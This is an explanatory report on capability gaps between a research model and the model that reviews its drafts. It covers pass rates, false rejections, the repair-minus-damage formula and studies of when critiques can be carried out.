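# Capability gaps between a research model and its reviewer

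## What does a reviewer do for a research model, and what is a capability gap between them?

An AI research system often contains two language models. The research model, or generator, produces a draft, which may be a solution, a program, a plan, a proof or a whole paper. The reviewer, or critic, judges the draft. The research model usually then revises it too, acting as the refiner. The capability gap between the research model and its reviewer is the difference in how well each does the task alone. Such gaps are common, and Tanveer (2026) notes in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* that developers increasingly give the roles to models of different strength because running a top model at every stage is expensive.

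*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) introduced a loop in which a single model drafts, gives feedback and revises. Newer systems give these roles to different models. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) describes one in which a research agent running on OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol has twelve hours to find its own question, carry out the study on public data and write a paper. The agent draws up 15 to 17 candidate questions and sends its top five to a critic, OpenAI's gpt-6-astra, which returns a single critique for about two dollars. The critic sees neither the agent's scores nor its favourite. After the agent writes a first draft of the paper, a reviewer from another company, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, re-runs the analysis from the agent's records and writes a report with a verdict, six scores and numbered findings. The agent then has two hours to respond.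 It decides which of the critic's and reviewer's points to adopt.

Over five runs the critic raised 119 points, and the agent adopted 89 of them wholly or in part. None changed the agent's research question, but they did change how it measured things. In a study of crop diversity in Switzerland, for instance, the agent switched its reference data from a classified map to farmers' own declarations, because the map's errors would have affected both calibration and validation if it had used the same map for both.

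The reviewer's report came later and mostly criticized the interpretation of the results. Its most serious finding was that the abstract of a wetlands study presented satellite data as improving the matching of similar sites, even though planned control runs with scrambled data had produced changes just as large. The agent rewrote the result as "not established". Across the five papers, it adopted 29 of the reviewer's 40 findings in full and the other 11 in part. This is evidence that the agent was responsive, but not that the papers improved, because the reviewer never saw the final versions and Fujimura did not compare the papers before and after either step.

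Larger systems use the same loop. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) had swarms of coding agents work on optimization theory and physical science, with a fresh agent reviewing every result. Within weeks, the agents had produced work that Gusev and Bernal Neira think would take them months to check. If people cannot keep up, models will do more of the checking, and how well they do it will matter much more.

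### Verdict and critique

A review contains a verdict and a critique. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026), which describes a workflow for competition problems, puts the verdict, accept or revise, on the top line. The critique follows as a list of findings, each with a location in the draft, a type of error, the evidence for it and the smallest repair that would resolve it.

The verdict works as a filter. In Tanveer's experiments, a draft that the reviewer accepts becomes the final answer, and only a rejected draft goes back for revision. Some systems use only verdicts. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) drew 64 answers to each problem, had a second model mark each one correct or incorrect, and kept those it marked correct. Such a system has no revision step, so the reviewer can help only by judging answers accurately.

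The critique changes nothing until the refiner acts on it. It can identify the wrong error, or describe the right one too vaguely to help. The refiner may also ignore the critique or be unable to follow it.

The *Self-Refine* experiments, on models that are now several generations old, include an example of the verdict failing and one of the critique failing. On mathematics problems, the feedback loop added at most 0.2 percentage points. Madaan and colleagues traced this to the verdict, since ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the problems was that everything looked good. When an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong, the gain rose to five points or more. On sentiment reversal, which means rewriting a text to express the opposite feeling, the score depended on the content of the critique. ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none.

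A reviewer that is good at finding errors does not necessarily get them fixed. Tanveer cites a comparison by Yang and colleagues on 4,181 mathematics problems, in which a pipeline with a dedicated reviewer identified errors more reliably than a group discussion among models (a precision of 0.861 against 0.644). The pipeline's final answers were nevertheless worse, because its critiques were less likely to change them.

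### Measuring the gap

Capability here means the share of problems a model solves alone. Zhou and colleagues define it as a pass rate. For a single problem *x*, the pass rate *p*(*x*) is the probability that one attempt ends in the right answer. Over a set *D* of problems it is the average:

*p*(*D*) = (1/|*D*|) × Σ *p*(*x*), summed over every *x* in *D*.

A model's pass rate on a problem, *p*(*x*), is estimated from 64 attempts, so a model that gets 16 right has a pass rate of 0.25. The reviewer attempts the same problems as the research model, without seeing a draft. The capability gap is the difference between their pass rates. In Tanveer's study, the research model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, solved 52 of 100 olympiad problems, while the weakest reviewer, Llama-3.1-8B, solved almost none, a gap of about 52 percentage points.

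The measured gap depends on the problems as much as on the models. Two models that both solve nearly every easy problem may be far apart on hard ones. Measuring the gap also requires an answer key, which limits its use in research. Nobody can look up whether satellite data help to match wetlands, so Fujimura's system has no measured gap in this sense, and its size can only be guessed from the models' results on other tests.

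A reviewer's skill at reviewing is distinct from its own pass rate and takes two numbers to describe, the share of correct drafts it accepts and the share of wrong drafts it rejects. A reviewer that accepts everything scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, whatever its pass rate. Zhou and colleagues average the two shares into a "balanced accuracy", which is 0.5 for this reviewer, no better than random guessing. They also found that review skill generally rises with the pass rate, though how closely varies with the difficulty of the problem.

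A reviewer can therefore err by rejecting a correct draft (a false rejection) or accepting a wrong one (a false acceptance). Many papers call these errors "false positives" and "false negatives" instead, but they disagree about which is which. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) treats correct code as the positive case, so rejecting it is a false negative. Zhou and colleagues do the same. In *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026), the positive case is a defect, so a false positive is a correct database query that a model flagged as faulty. (One DeepSeek model wrongly flagged 47% of the correct queries, and o3-mini flagged none of them.) *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026), which covers engineering requirements, also uses "false positive" for a valid requirement that a model flags. In this report, "positive" means correct work.

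| What the reviewer does | Plain name | If "positive" means correct work | If "positive" means a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts a correct draft | correct acceptance | true positive | true negative |
| Rejects a correct draft | false rejection | false negative | false positive |
| Accepts a wrong draft | false acceptance | false positive | false negative |
| Rejects a wrong draft | correct rejection | true negative | true positive |

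The meaning of "recall" is reversed in the same way. Tanveer uses the word for the share of wrong answers that the reviewer rejects, which Zhou and colleagues call the true negative rate.

### When checking is easier than solving

A model with a low pass rate may still review well, because checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. Factoring is the standard example. A security company published RSA-250, a 250-digit product of two large primes, as a challenge. Checking the primes takes one multiplication, but finding them took roughly 2,700 core-years (the work of one processor core running for 2,700 years), according to *RSA-250 Factored* (2020), a post on Bruce Schneier's blog.

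A reviewer who could never have factored a large number can still check its factors perfectly. In September 2026 the engineer Eric Lu posted a 130-digit factor of RSA-260 with almost no account of how he had found it. Anyone could still confirm the factor with a single division, according to Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives both factors of a larger number, found with the help of Claude, and any reader can check them by multiplying.

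*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that anyone with a reliable checker also has a solver, since they can propose candidates and test each until one passes. Solving then differs from checking in the amount of computation this search takes, and whether a clever method can always avoid the search is the P versus NP question in computer science. With facts, the advantage of checking is more like the advantage of picking a name from a list over remembering it, a comparison that *The Future of Facts* (2026) takes from cognitive science. The same paper notes that language models can prefer a stronger model's output to their own while being unable to match it.

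*Hard2Verify* (2025) provides some direct evidence from difficult mathematics. Three models wrote solutions to open-ended problems and then checked their own steps, with human annotations as the standard. On nearly all problems, the models judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. This takes less skill at checking than it may seem, because a model that approved all of its own steps would be right about exactly the steps it had written correctly. The two shares would then be equal even if it caught no mistakes.

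The argument also requires the draft to contain something that makes it easy to check. Computer scientists call this a certificate, and for a factoring problem it is the two prime factors. Much work has no certificate. Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, observes that adding two 900-digit numbers takes as long to check as to do, and that following someone else's data-processing code can take as long as writing one's own. Fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but testing it takes years. Wei adds that preparing an answer key or a thorough set of tests can make some slow checks quick. A proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, does this for part of mathematics.

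*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that no deterministic verifier, however well prepared, can be right every time on tasks where the visible input does not determine which outputs are acceptable. A language model can also lose the advantage of checking an answer over producing one if it solves the problem itself as part of the check. Zhou and colleagues observed that verifiers tend to do this, working out their own answer and comparing it with the draft's.

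Accepting a proof is also harder than rejecting it in one respect. The reviewer can reject a proof by pointing to a single bad step, and the research model can then check that objection. Approving the proof requires ruling out errors in every step, and the reviewer can't point to any single step that justifies the approval.

Some claims in a research paper are easier to check than others. In Fujimura's runs, a draft took between 6.5 and 11.7 hours of active work, and its review took 20 to 73 minutes, which was enough for the reviewer to reproduce the reported numbers in all five drafts. But the reviewer did this by running the agent's own code, and Fujimura is clear that this cannot establish whether the reference labels were right or the interpretation valid. A reviewer has to rely on its judgement for those points. *Rubric Curriculum RL* says that choosing drafts by such a judgement raises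 their expected quality but does not guarantee that any of them is correct.

### The two mismatches

When the reviewer is more capable than the research model, its verdicts will often be good, but the refiner may be unable to act on its critiques. For example, the reviewer may correctly identify that a proof needs a quite different approach, but the refiner cannot carry it out. The reachability gap is the distance between what a critique requires and what the refiner can do. It is a problem only for systems that revise drafts. A system that only filters them, like Zhou and colleagues', can discard a bad draft and take another, provided the research model sometimes gets the problem right.

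If the research model is more capable than the reviewer, the reviewer's verdict becomes doubtful. The reviewer may reject a correct argument because it cannot follow a step, and then ask the research model to fix something that was already right. It may also miss an error in the draft, which is a real danger with strong research models, since Zhou and colleagues found their errors harder to detect than those of weak models. How much the gap matters depends on the certificate. A reviewer that trails by 52 points can still check a factorization perfectly, but it has little basis for a verdict when checking means redoing the work.

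Both mismatches can also occur in one pair of models. A pass rate is an average, and a reviewer that is better at statistics than the research model may be worse at programming. It could request an analysis that the research model cannot carry out and reject code that works, both on the same paper.

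## How does a review change the final answer?

A capability gap between the two models matters only if it changes the final answer. To see when it does, Tanveer had three reviewers judge the research model's 100 olympiad drafts, 52 of which were correct. The reviewers were the research model itself, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (self-review), OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, and the far weaker Llama-3.1-8B.

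Each reviewer saw the problem and the draft but not the correct answer. If the reviewer rejected the draft, the research model got it back with the critique and revised it once. The problems came from Omni-MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. Tanveer used only those with a plain number as the answer, so that a program could grade every answer by exact match.

A revision may turn a wrong answer into a right one (a repair), a right answer into a wrong one (damage), or a wrong answer into a different wrong answer (a miscorrection). It may also leave the answer unchanged.

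| | Self-review | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers correct (52 without review) | 58 | 64 | 52 |
| Wrong drafts rejected, out of 48 | 41 (0.85) | 27 (0.56) | 2 (0.04) |
| – repair | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| – miscorrection | 23 | 12 | 0 |
| – answer unchanged | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Correct drafts rejected, out of 52 | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| – damage | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| – answer unchanged | 15 | 1 | 0 |

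Self-review caught the most errors but gained only half as many points as gpt-oss-20b. It repaired three fewer answers than gpt-oss-20b and damaged three, and each of these accounts for half of the six-point difference.

The gain from gpt-oss-20b is unlikely to be luck. If reviews broke answers as often as they fixed them, a split as lopsided as 12 to 0 would occur in about one in 2,000 experiments. Self-review's split of 9 to 3 would occur in about one in seven, so its gain may well be luck. The difference between self-review's 58 and gpt-oss-20b's 64 could also be luck (*p* = 0.238), and Tanveer does not claim that gpt-oss-20b beats self-review on accuracy.

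### Repairs minus damage

Only repairs and damage change the score, which makes the effect of a review easy to calculate. Let *p* be the share of drafts that are correct. The reviewer rejects a share *r* of the wrong drafts, and the research model repairs a share *u* of those. The reviewer also rejects a share *f* of the correct drafts, and the revision spoils a share *d* of those. Then:

gain = (1 − *p*)·*r*·*u* − *p*·*f*·*d*

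For Tanveer's two active reviewers, this gives:

- Self-review: 0.48 × 0.854 × 0.220 − 0.52 × 0.346 × 0.167 = 0.09 − 0.03 = +6 points
- gpt-oss-20b: 0.48 × 0.563 × 0.444 − 0.52 × 0.019 × 0 = 0.12 − 0 = +12 points

*The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) gives the same formula in different notation for models that revise their own answers. The formula is true by definition, so it always matches the data that the rates came from. It is useful for showing what would happen if one of the rates were different.

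The most important of these is *p*. A better research model leaves fewer wrong drafts to repair and more correct ones to spoil. Self-review repaired 18.75% of all wrong drafts (*r*·*u*) and spoiled 5.8% of all correct ones (*f*·*d*). If those rates stayed constant, self-review would spoil more drafts than it repaired once *p* exceeded 0.1875 / (0.1875 + 0.0577), or about 0.76.

That threshold is rough because it is based on three damaged answers. It would be 0.91 with one damaged answer and 0.62 with six. Zero damaged answers out of 52 also does not prove that gpt-oss-20b is safe at every *p*. Its true damage rate could still be over 5%, which would put its threshold at about 0.8.

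Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, calculates that for a review to break even, the repair rate must be *p*/(1 − *p*) times the damage rate, where *p* is the share of answers that were correct before review. The required ratio rises from 3 at *p* = 0.75 to 19 at *p* = 0.95. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) makes the same point about self-correction, where a small harm rate can cancel a much larger recovery rate if most answers start out correct.

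An older result that Reitich reanalyses shows this when initial accuracy is high. GPT-4 got 191 of 200 school mathematics problems right, but only 183 after one round of self-correction. It had only nine wrong answers to repair, so damaging ten or more right ones would have lowered the score even if it repaired all nine. The published totals imply that it damaged between 8 and 17. When the experimenters told the model which answers were wrong and left the others alone, no right answers could be damaged, and the score rose to 195.

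The assumption of constant rates is weak, though. Reitich tested it on arithmetic problems of different depths and found that rates pooled over all problems could give bad predictions when the mix of depths changed. A stronger research model would probably change all four rates as well as *p*. For example, its remaining errors might be harder to find, or it might be better at telling a good critique from a bad one.

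The rates also depend on which model is helping which. In another of Reitich's experiments, one model solved arithmetic problems after being given another model's worked solution. Llama 3.2 scored 83.8% alone and 67.4% with Mistral's help, which fixed 32 wrong answers but made 114 correct ones wrong. With the roles reversed, Mistral went from 34.6% to 85.2%, with 263 answers fixed and 10 made wrong. Unlike a critique, a worked solution gives the second model an answer to copy. Still, the weaker model's input made the stronger model much less accurate, which Llama-3.1-8B's reviews did not do in Tanveer's experiment.

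### When the research model ignores the reviewer

Self-review's damage rate looks low mainly because the research model kept its answer after most of the false rejections. The reviewer rejected 18 correct drafts, but the research model changed its answer in only three of those cases (in one, from the correct 17 to 7). Each problem has only one right answer, so all three changes made the answer wrong.

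If the research model had changed its answer after all 18 false rejections, it would have lost another 15 correct answers and scored 43, compared with 52 without review. This assumes that its responses to correct critiques stayed the same. The model also kept nine wrong answers that the reviewer had rightly rejected. If it had corrected all nine as well, it would have scored 52, the same as without review.

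A bad reviewer can therefore look helpful, judged by final accuracy alone, when the damage rate is low. In the formula, a large *f* does little harm as long as *d* is small, and *d* depends on the research model as well as on the critique. If the research model is replaced with one that follows critiques more often, or is told to follow every critique, the false rejections will turn more correct answers into wrong ones. With *d* at 1 and the other rates unchanged, self-review would do harm once *p* passed 0.35.

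The research model kept its answer after 83% of the false rejections but only 22% of the justified ones. These shares would have been similar if the model were simply reluctant to revise, so it seems to have been more selective than Tanveer's term "revision inertia" implies. It may have solved the problem again each time and got the same result more often where it had been right to begin with, so an unchanged answer doesn't show that it disregarded the critique.

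Research systems may have less protection against a reviewer's mistakes. Fujimura's research agent adopted all 40 of its reviewer's findings at least in part, so a mistaken finding would have had a good chance of getting into the paper. The agent also can't check a paper the way it could check a numerical problem, by solving it again and seeing whether the answer is the same.

Ignoring critiques can also hurt results. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared a pipeline with an open discussion and found that ignored critiques held the pipeline back. Both designs worked on Omni-MATH problems with copies of the same model, gpt-oss-120b, so there was no capability gap. In the pipeline, a planner, a solver and a reviewer worked in turn. In the open discussion, three equals debated a shared answer and all had to approve it before submission. Both designs could try again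 after a failed submission.

| | Pipeline | Open discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Share of rejected drafts that were really wrong (precision) | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Share of wrong drafts rejected | 75.4% | 87.2% |
| Answer changed after a justified rejection (uptake) | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Answer repaired after a justified rejection | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Correct answer kept after a false rejection | 92% | 71% |
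| Final accuracy | 85.2% | 89.2% |

The formula shows that higher uptake gave the open discussion a larger net gain than the pipeline, even though its revisions spoiled far more correct answers. For every 100 wrong drafts that the pipeline's reviewer rejected, it also rejected about 16 correct ones. The revisions repaired five answers and spoiled one, for a net gain of about four. In the open discussion, there were about 55 false rejections for every 100 justified ones, and the revisions repaired 29 answers and spoiled 16, for a net gain of about 12.

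The designs differ in too many other ways to attribute the whole gain to uptake. The open discussion used about 50% more tokens, and three models discussed each problem before any of them submitted an answer. Yang and colleagues also tried two changes within the pipeline. When they required the solver to acknowledge the critique, uptake fell to 17.5% and final accuracy to 82.5%. The solver could write the acknowledgement without changing its answer. Putting the critique directly into the solver's working context raised accuracy to 86.3% even though uptake, at 22.7%, was lower than in the original pipeline, so something other than uptake must have helped.

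The ranking reversed with a weaker model, Gemma 3 27B. On 835 of the problems, it reached 65.6% in the pipeline and 58.7% in the open discussion, even though uptake was 9.2% in the pipeline and 74.2% in the discussion. The discussion's first submissions were right 38.3% of the time, compared with 42.6% for a single attempt without discussion. High uptake helps only when the critiques and revisions are good enough, and here they probably weren't.

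### Revisions that stay wrong

Even when the research model acts on a justified rejection, it often replaces one wrong answer with another. In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) found that between 53% and 94% of changed answers were wrong across 14 combinations of model, benchmark and method. The share was highest for a very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, on school mathematics.

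Tanveer describes this as the share of revisions that are wrong after a model flags an error, but Nilayam and colleagues' experiments had no separate reviewer and no verdict. In some, three copies of a model debated over five rounds, and in others a single model reviewed its own answer. They counted any changed answer as a "detection". On the same measure, Tanveer found that 26 of 35 changed answers were wrong for self-review (74%) and 12 of 24 for gpt-oss-20b (50%), so the better reviewer falls just below the bottom of Nilayam and colleagues' range.

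*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) supports the same conclusion. On one set of questions with objectively correct answers, five models revised their wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as their correct ones. They evidently had some idea of where the errors were, but revising barely improved their accuracy.

Accuracy can rise even when most changed answers are wrong, because a miscorrection only replaces an answer that was already wrong. Nilayam and colleagues conclude that more agents or more rounds cannot raise expected accuracy under these conditions, but this doesn't follow. In Tanveer's experiment, half of gpt-oss-20b's changes failed and accuracy still rose by 12 points. In Nilayam and colleagues' own data, copies of GPT-4.1 debated problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and accuracy rose from 36.7% to 45.2% although 84% of the changed answers were wrong.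 They think majority voting among the copies may explain much of that rise.

A review raises accuracy only if it corrects more wrong answers than it spoils correct ones, and the reported figures for spoiled answers don't fit together. Changes to correct answers reportedly made up less than 2% of all changes. But when GPT-4.1 reviewed its own answers to graduate-level science questions, it changed 126 answers, of which about 43 became correct, and accuracy still fell by two points, or about 12 answers. So about 55 correct answers must have been lost. Some of these may have been answers that the grading program couldn't read after the revision, since the count of changes leaves those out.

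Answers that the grading program can't read can distort the results in either direction. Chen and colleagues separated real changes of answer from cases where the program could read only one of the two versions. In five tests on two very large models, revision raised measured accuracy by up to 27.5 points, but there was no net gain among the answers that were readable both times. The models had gained from a second chance to state their answer properly. Some of Tanveer's repairs could be of this kind, but that is less likely because the grader there uses the last number in the response when the answer line is missing.

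### Was capability the cause?

Tanveer concludes that a reviewer's capability much more clearly determines which drafts it rejects than how well the research model then repairs them. The weakest reviewer, Llama-3.1-8B, couldn't solve the problems itself and accepted 98 of 100 drafts, nearly half of them wrong. This gives some support to the claim about rejection, but the model was sensitive to the prompt and had returned mostly empty text with an earlier, longer one.

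The comparison between self-review and review by gpt-oss-20b is harder to interpret, because it isn't clear which of the two models is more capable. Tanveer calls gpt-oss-20b "mid-tier" but doesn't report how many of the 100 problems it can solve. In archived AIME results from the testing company Vals AI, gpt-oss-20b scored 86.0% and a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 83.3%.

Both models' abilities also depend on how much reasoning they do. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that gpt-oss-20b scored 37.1%, 72.1% and 91.7% on the 2025 AIME at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* page lists four thinking levels for that model. Tanveer doesn't give the setting for either model. The research model averaged only 668 tokens per problem, which suggests that it did little reasoning. The "mid-tier" reviewer may in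 practice have been better at math than the research model, in which case its success would be unsurprising.

The reviewers also came from different model families. Self-review may have done badly because models are bad at judging their own work, however capable they are. Separating this effect from that of capability would require a stronger and a weaker reviewer from the same family, as well as an outside reviewer that solves as many problems as the research model.

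Tanveer showed every reviewer only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, to stay within a provider's rate limit. A reviewer that can't see the opening steps has to trust them or solve the problem itself. The models may have coped with this differently, and reviewers that see a whole draft may behave differently from the ones tested here.

Even after this change, 16 of gpt-oss-20b's 100 reviews were cut off and unusable, and Tanveer counted them as acceptances. Tanveer notes that this can only lower the measured share of wrong drafts that the reviewer rejected. It could also hide false rejections. In the worst case, all 16 would have been rejections of correct drafts, raising the number of false rejections from 1 to 17, close to self-review's 18. That is very unlikely, because the long reviews were probably of hard problems, where the draft was more often wrong. If the lost reviews were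 spread evenly over correct and wrong drafts, there could be at most about nine false rejections.

The claim about repair is weaker. Tanveer says that once the research model attempted a change, the two reviewers had almost the same miscorrection rate, 39% against 43%. But those figures are shares of all rejections, including the ones that led to no change. Among the wrong drafts that the research model did change, 23 of 32 (72%) stayed wrong after self-review, compared with 12 of 24 (50%) after gpt-oss-20b's reviews. These samples are too small to show that gpt-oss-20b's critiques were more useful, but they don't show that the two reviewers' critiques were equally useful either.

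The two reviewers also rejected different drafts. gpt-oss-20b let 21 wrong drafts through, and the 27 it caught may have been easier to repair. A fair comparison would have both reviewers critique the same wrong drafts.

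## When is feedback too hard for the research model to carry out?

To turn a sound critique into a better draft, the refiner has to understand the requested change, find the right place in the draft, make the change and leave the rest intact. A weak refiner can fail at any of these.

*CodeReviewQA* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests the steps separately for code review. It gave 72 open models multiple-choice questions about 900 real review comments from software projects. The questions asked whether a comment called for code to be added, deleted or modified, which lines it concerned, and which of several revisions would satisfy it. Llama-3.2-3B, with 3 billion parameters, recognized the kind of change 78.8% of the time, about as often as Qwen2.5-72B (79.8%), which has 72 billion. But it found the right lines only 0.8% of the time, against 64.2% for the larger model, and chose the right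 revision 9.9% of the time, against 97.1%.

The 0.8% overstates the weakness. An answer counted only if the model chose correctly under every ordering of the options, so a slight preference for option A was enough to fail. The same small model wrote exactly the right revision for 25.9% of the comments, so in those cases it must have found the lines or, as Lin and colleagues suspect, memorized the code.

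Trying to follow feedback can make an answer worse. In *CriticGen* (2026), models revised answers after feedback on one item of a grading rubric. Mistral-7B made 27% of the answers worse on that same item, compared with about 4% for Qwen2.5-32B. Size explains only part of this difference, because Qwen2.5-7B, which is about the same size as Mistral-7B, made about 11% worse. *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* (2026) describes a 0.6B refiner that introduced new errors when given a correct critique that a 32B refiner could use.

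Even capable systems have trouble fixing one problem in a report without making other parts worse. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. Each agent received feedback on one criterion that its report had failed to meet. The agents fixed the problem over 90% of the time, but the revisions lowered the grades on an average of 31% of the criteria that a report had already fully or partly covered. Four of the five agents ended up with reports that covered less than before.

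Some of that 31% may come from inconsistent grading by the model that did it, but most probably doesn't, because the rate for two of the agents fell from between 25% and 30% to about 10% when a separate model made the edits. That model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, is fairly small, so the damage seems to depend more on how the agents revise than on how capable they are. The separate editor did not protect the citations, though. With OpenAI's agent, the share of cited claims that their sources supported fell by 22 points without the editor and by 30 points with it.

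### A better critic or a better refiner?

Tanveer's experiment could not separate the reviewer's part in a repair from the research model's. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing one model at a time. They used 1,000 prompts from WritingBench, a set of writing tasks with no single right answer. In some comparisons, the same refiner revised the same draft after a critique from either a smaller or a larger critic. In others, a smaller and a larger refiner revised the same draft after the same critique.

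A judge model, gpt-oss-120B, scored the quality of each critique without seeing the revision. It also scored uptake, or how far the revision carried out the critique (Kim and colleagues call this adherence). WritingBench's evaluator scored the drafts and revisions, and the gain is the revision's score minus the draft's. The table shows how much each score changed, on a ten-point scale, when the larger model replaced the smaller one. The larger critic and refiner had 32B parameters for Qwen and 70B for Llama, and the smaller critic always had 8B.

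| Model that wrote the draft | Larger critic: critique quality | Larger critic: uptake | Larger critic: gain | Larger refiner: uptake | Larger refiner: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +0.165 | −0.169 | +0.060 | +1.296 | +0.375 |
| Qwen3-8B | +0.132 | −0.223 | +0.094 | +1.001 | +0.314 |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.102 | +0.014 | +0.017 | – | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.320 | +0.039 | +0.134 | +1.759 | +0.561 |
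| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.331 | +0.005 | +0.146 | +1.094 | +0.322 |

In the Qwen3-8B row, replacing the 8B critic with the 32B critic while keeping the 8B refiner added 0.094 to the gain. Then replacing the 8B refiner with the 32B refiner added another 0.314, more than three times as much. For Llama-3.1-8B, the better refiner added about twice as much as the better critic.

Larger critics never reduced the average gain. The two small Qwen refiners carried out less of the larger critic's feedback, but their drafts improved slightly more with it. The Llama refiners showed no drop in uptake, even though the 3B model received critiques from a 70B model. A large capability gap therefore doesn't always produce a reachability gap.

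Kim and colleagues conclude that a critique's usefulness depends on the model that has to carry it out. Uptake rose with larger refiners, which supports this well. The gains are weaker evidence, because the larger critics' critiques were only 0.10 to 0.33 points better, which left little improvement for the refiner to pass on. A larger refiner may also improve a draft more without any critique, but Kim and colleagues did not test the larger refiners without one.

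In the control for Qwen3-8B, revising without a critique raised the score by 0.97 points on a 100-point scale. Revising with critiques from gpt-oss-120B raised it by 1.49 points, so about two-thirds of that gain came from having a second try. A critic trained for this refiner raised the score by 2.78 points, so the refiner had not reached its limit with gpt-oss-120B's critiques.

### A critique that asked for a redesign

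One of Kim and colleagues' examples shows how a better critique can lead to lower uptake. Qwen3-8B had to revise a martial-arts story so that calligraphy shaped its characters, conflict and themes. It revised the same draft twice, once after a critique from Qwen3-8B and once after one from Qwen3-32B.

| | 8B critic | 32B critic |
|---|---|---|
| Critique quality | 8.33 | 9.00 |
| Uptake | 8.75 | 3.50 |
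| What the critique asked for | Add a former rival, link calligraphy to freedom and show the journey's effect on society at the end | Make the symbolism, the antagonist's motives, the rival's story, the climax, a collective ending and the dialogue work together |
| What the refiner did | Added the rival, expanded the mentor's role and had villagers adopt the hero's calligraphy as a symbol of peace | Added a few symbols and one subtler exchange, but left the rival out of the climax and kept the preachy dialogue |

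The refiner could make the changes suggested by the 8B critic almost one at a time, but those suggested by the 32B critic depended on each other. Bringing the rival into the climax, for example, would also affect the antagonist's motives and the ending. The refiner made only the changes that it could make separately and never produced the redesign.

Uptake fell by 5.25 points in this example, far more than the average fall of 0.22 for this refiner. Kim and colleagues chose it and three others because the critique with the higher quality score had lower uptake, and they warn against concluding that smaller critics are generally better. Uptake scores also tend to be higher when the critique asks for less. A refiner that makes three out of three requested changes will score higher than one that makes four out of eight, even if the second refiner's draft is better. Kim and colleagues don't give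 quality scores for the two revised stories, so the story revised with the 32B critic's feedback may have been better.

In another of the four cases, the obstacle was partly a lack of information. The 32B critic's feedback on a report about quantum computing was that it should name recent studies and describe particular software tools. The refiner had only the prompt, the draft and the critique. It added some names, but its citations were poorly supported and it left out the software. A search tool might have helped more than a better model. Reviewers of research papers can easily make similar requests, such as for data the research model cannot obtain.

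Even simple requests can go unmet when the feedback contains several. The 32B critic's feedback on a love poem included requests for 12 to 14 lines, varied line lengths, concrete images, a progression through the seasons and a quiet ending. The revised poem had 17 lines, didn't progress through the seasons and ended with a grand declaration.

### Plans and reviews

Advice may be easier to follow when it is about existing work. In *Review Beats Planning*, Miller (2026) paired a 14B coding model with a 32B general reasoning model. In one setup, the reasoning model wrote a plan and the coder implemented it. In the other, the coder wrote a program first, the reasoning model reviewed it, and the coder fixed any reported bugs.

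On 164 Python problems from the HumanEval+ benchmark, the coder solved 78.0% alone, 75.6% with a plan and 87.8% with a review. The reasoning model was more capable at this task, solving 84.1% alone even with its explicit reasoning mode switched off.

It isn't clear that the plans did any harm. The drop from 78.0% to 75.6% is only four problems. Miller also counts 15 problems that the coder solved only without a plan and 14 that it solved only with one. That net loss of one problem matches the scores on the benchmark's original, less thorough tests.

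In 12 of the 15 failures, the plan was usable but the coder didn't carry it out correctly. In seven of these, the coder used a library function that the plan suggested but didn't import it. In the other five, the coder introduced bugs while implementing the plan's sound algorithm. The plan was at fault in the remaining three failures. Two plans dealt with edge cases that didn't exist, and one "corrected" a deliberately misspelled variable name, which broke the program.

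Reviews have a much clearer benefit, a net gain of 16 problems. Miller suggests that a review is easier to act on because it reports a specific bug, while a plan offers abstract guidance. That is plausible, but the comparison isn't entirely fair to planning because the review setup also gave the coder a list of permitted imports, which may have prevented the most common failure seen with plans.

Reviews helped less when the problem was loosely specified. On 378 problems from MBPP+, most of which have a one-line description and a single example, the gain was 2.3 points instead of 9.8. Miller attributes the smaller gain to the reviewer having to guess what the program was meant to do. Research questions are often specified even more loosely, so the smaller gain is probably the better guide for research.

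### Following advice without solving the problem

*Opera* (Mei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewer for coding agents that work on a task over many steps. The reviewer limits how much it asks for at once by raising one issue at a time and proposing the smallest correction that would fix it. It also gives a criterion for when the issue is resolved, and tracks separately whether the agent attempted the correction and whether the problem went away.

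In one task, an agent had to write a function that returned a built-in mailbox's ID, or "custom" for any other label. Its code compared each ID with the mailboxes' names instead of their IDs, so it would have treated every built-in mailbox as custom. Opera's note gave a failing input, "0", and explained what to compare it with. When the agent tested a copy of the logic, Opera updated the note to say that it should call the actual function. The agent did so and solved the task, which it had failed in all three runs without Opera.

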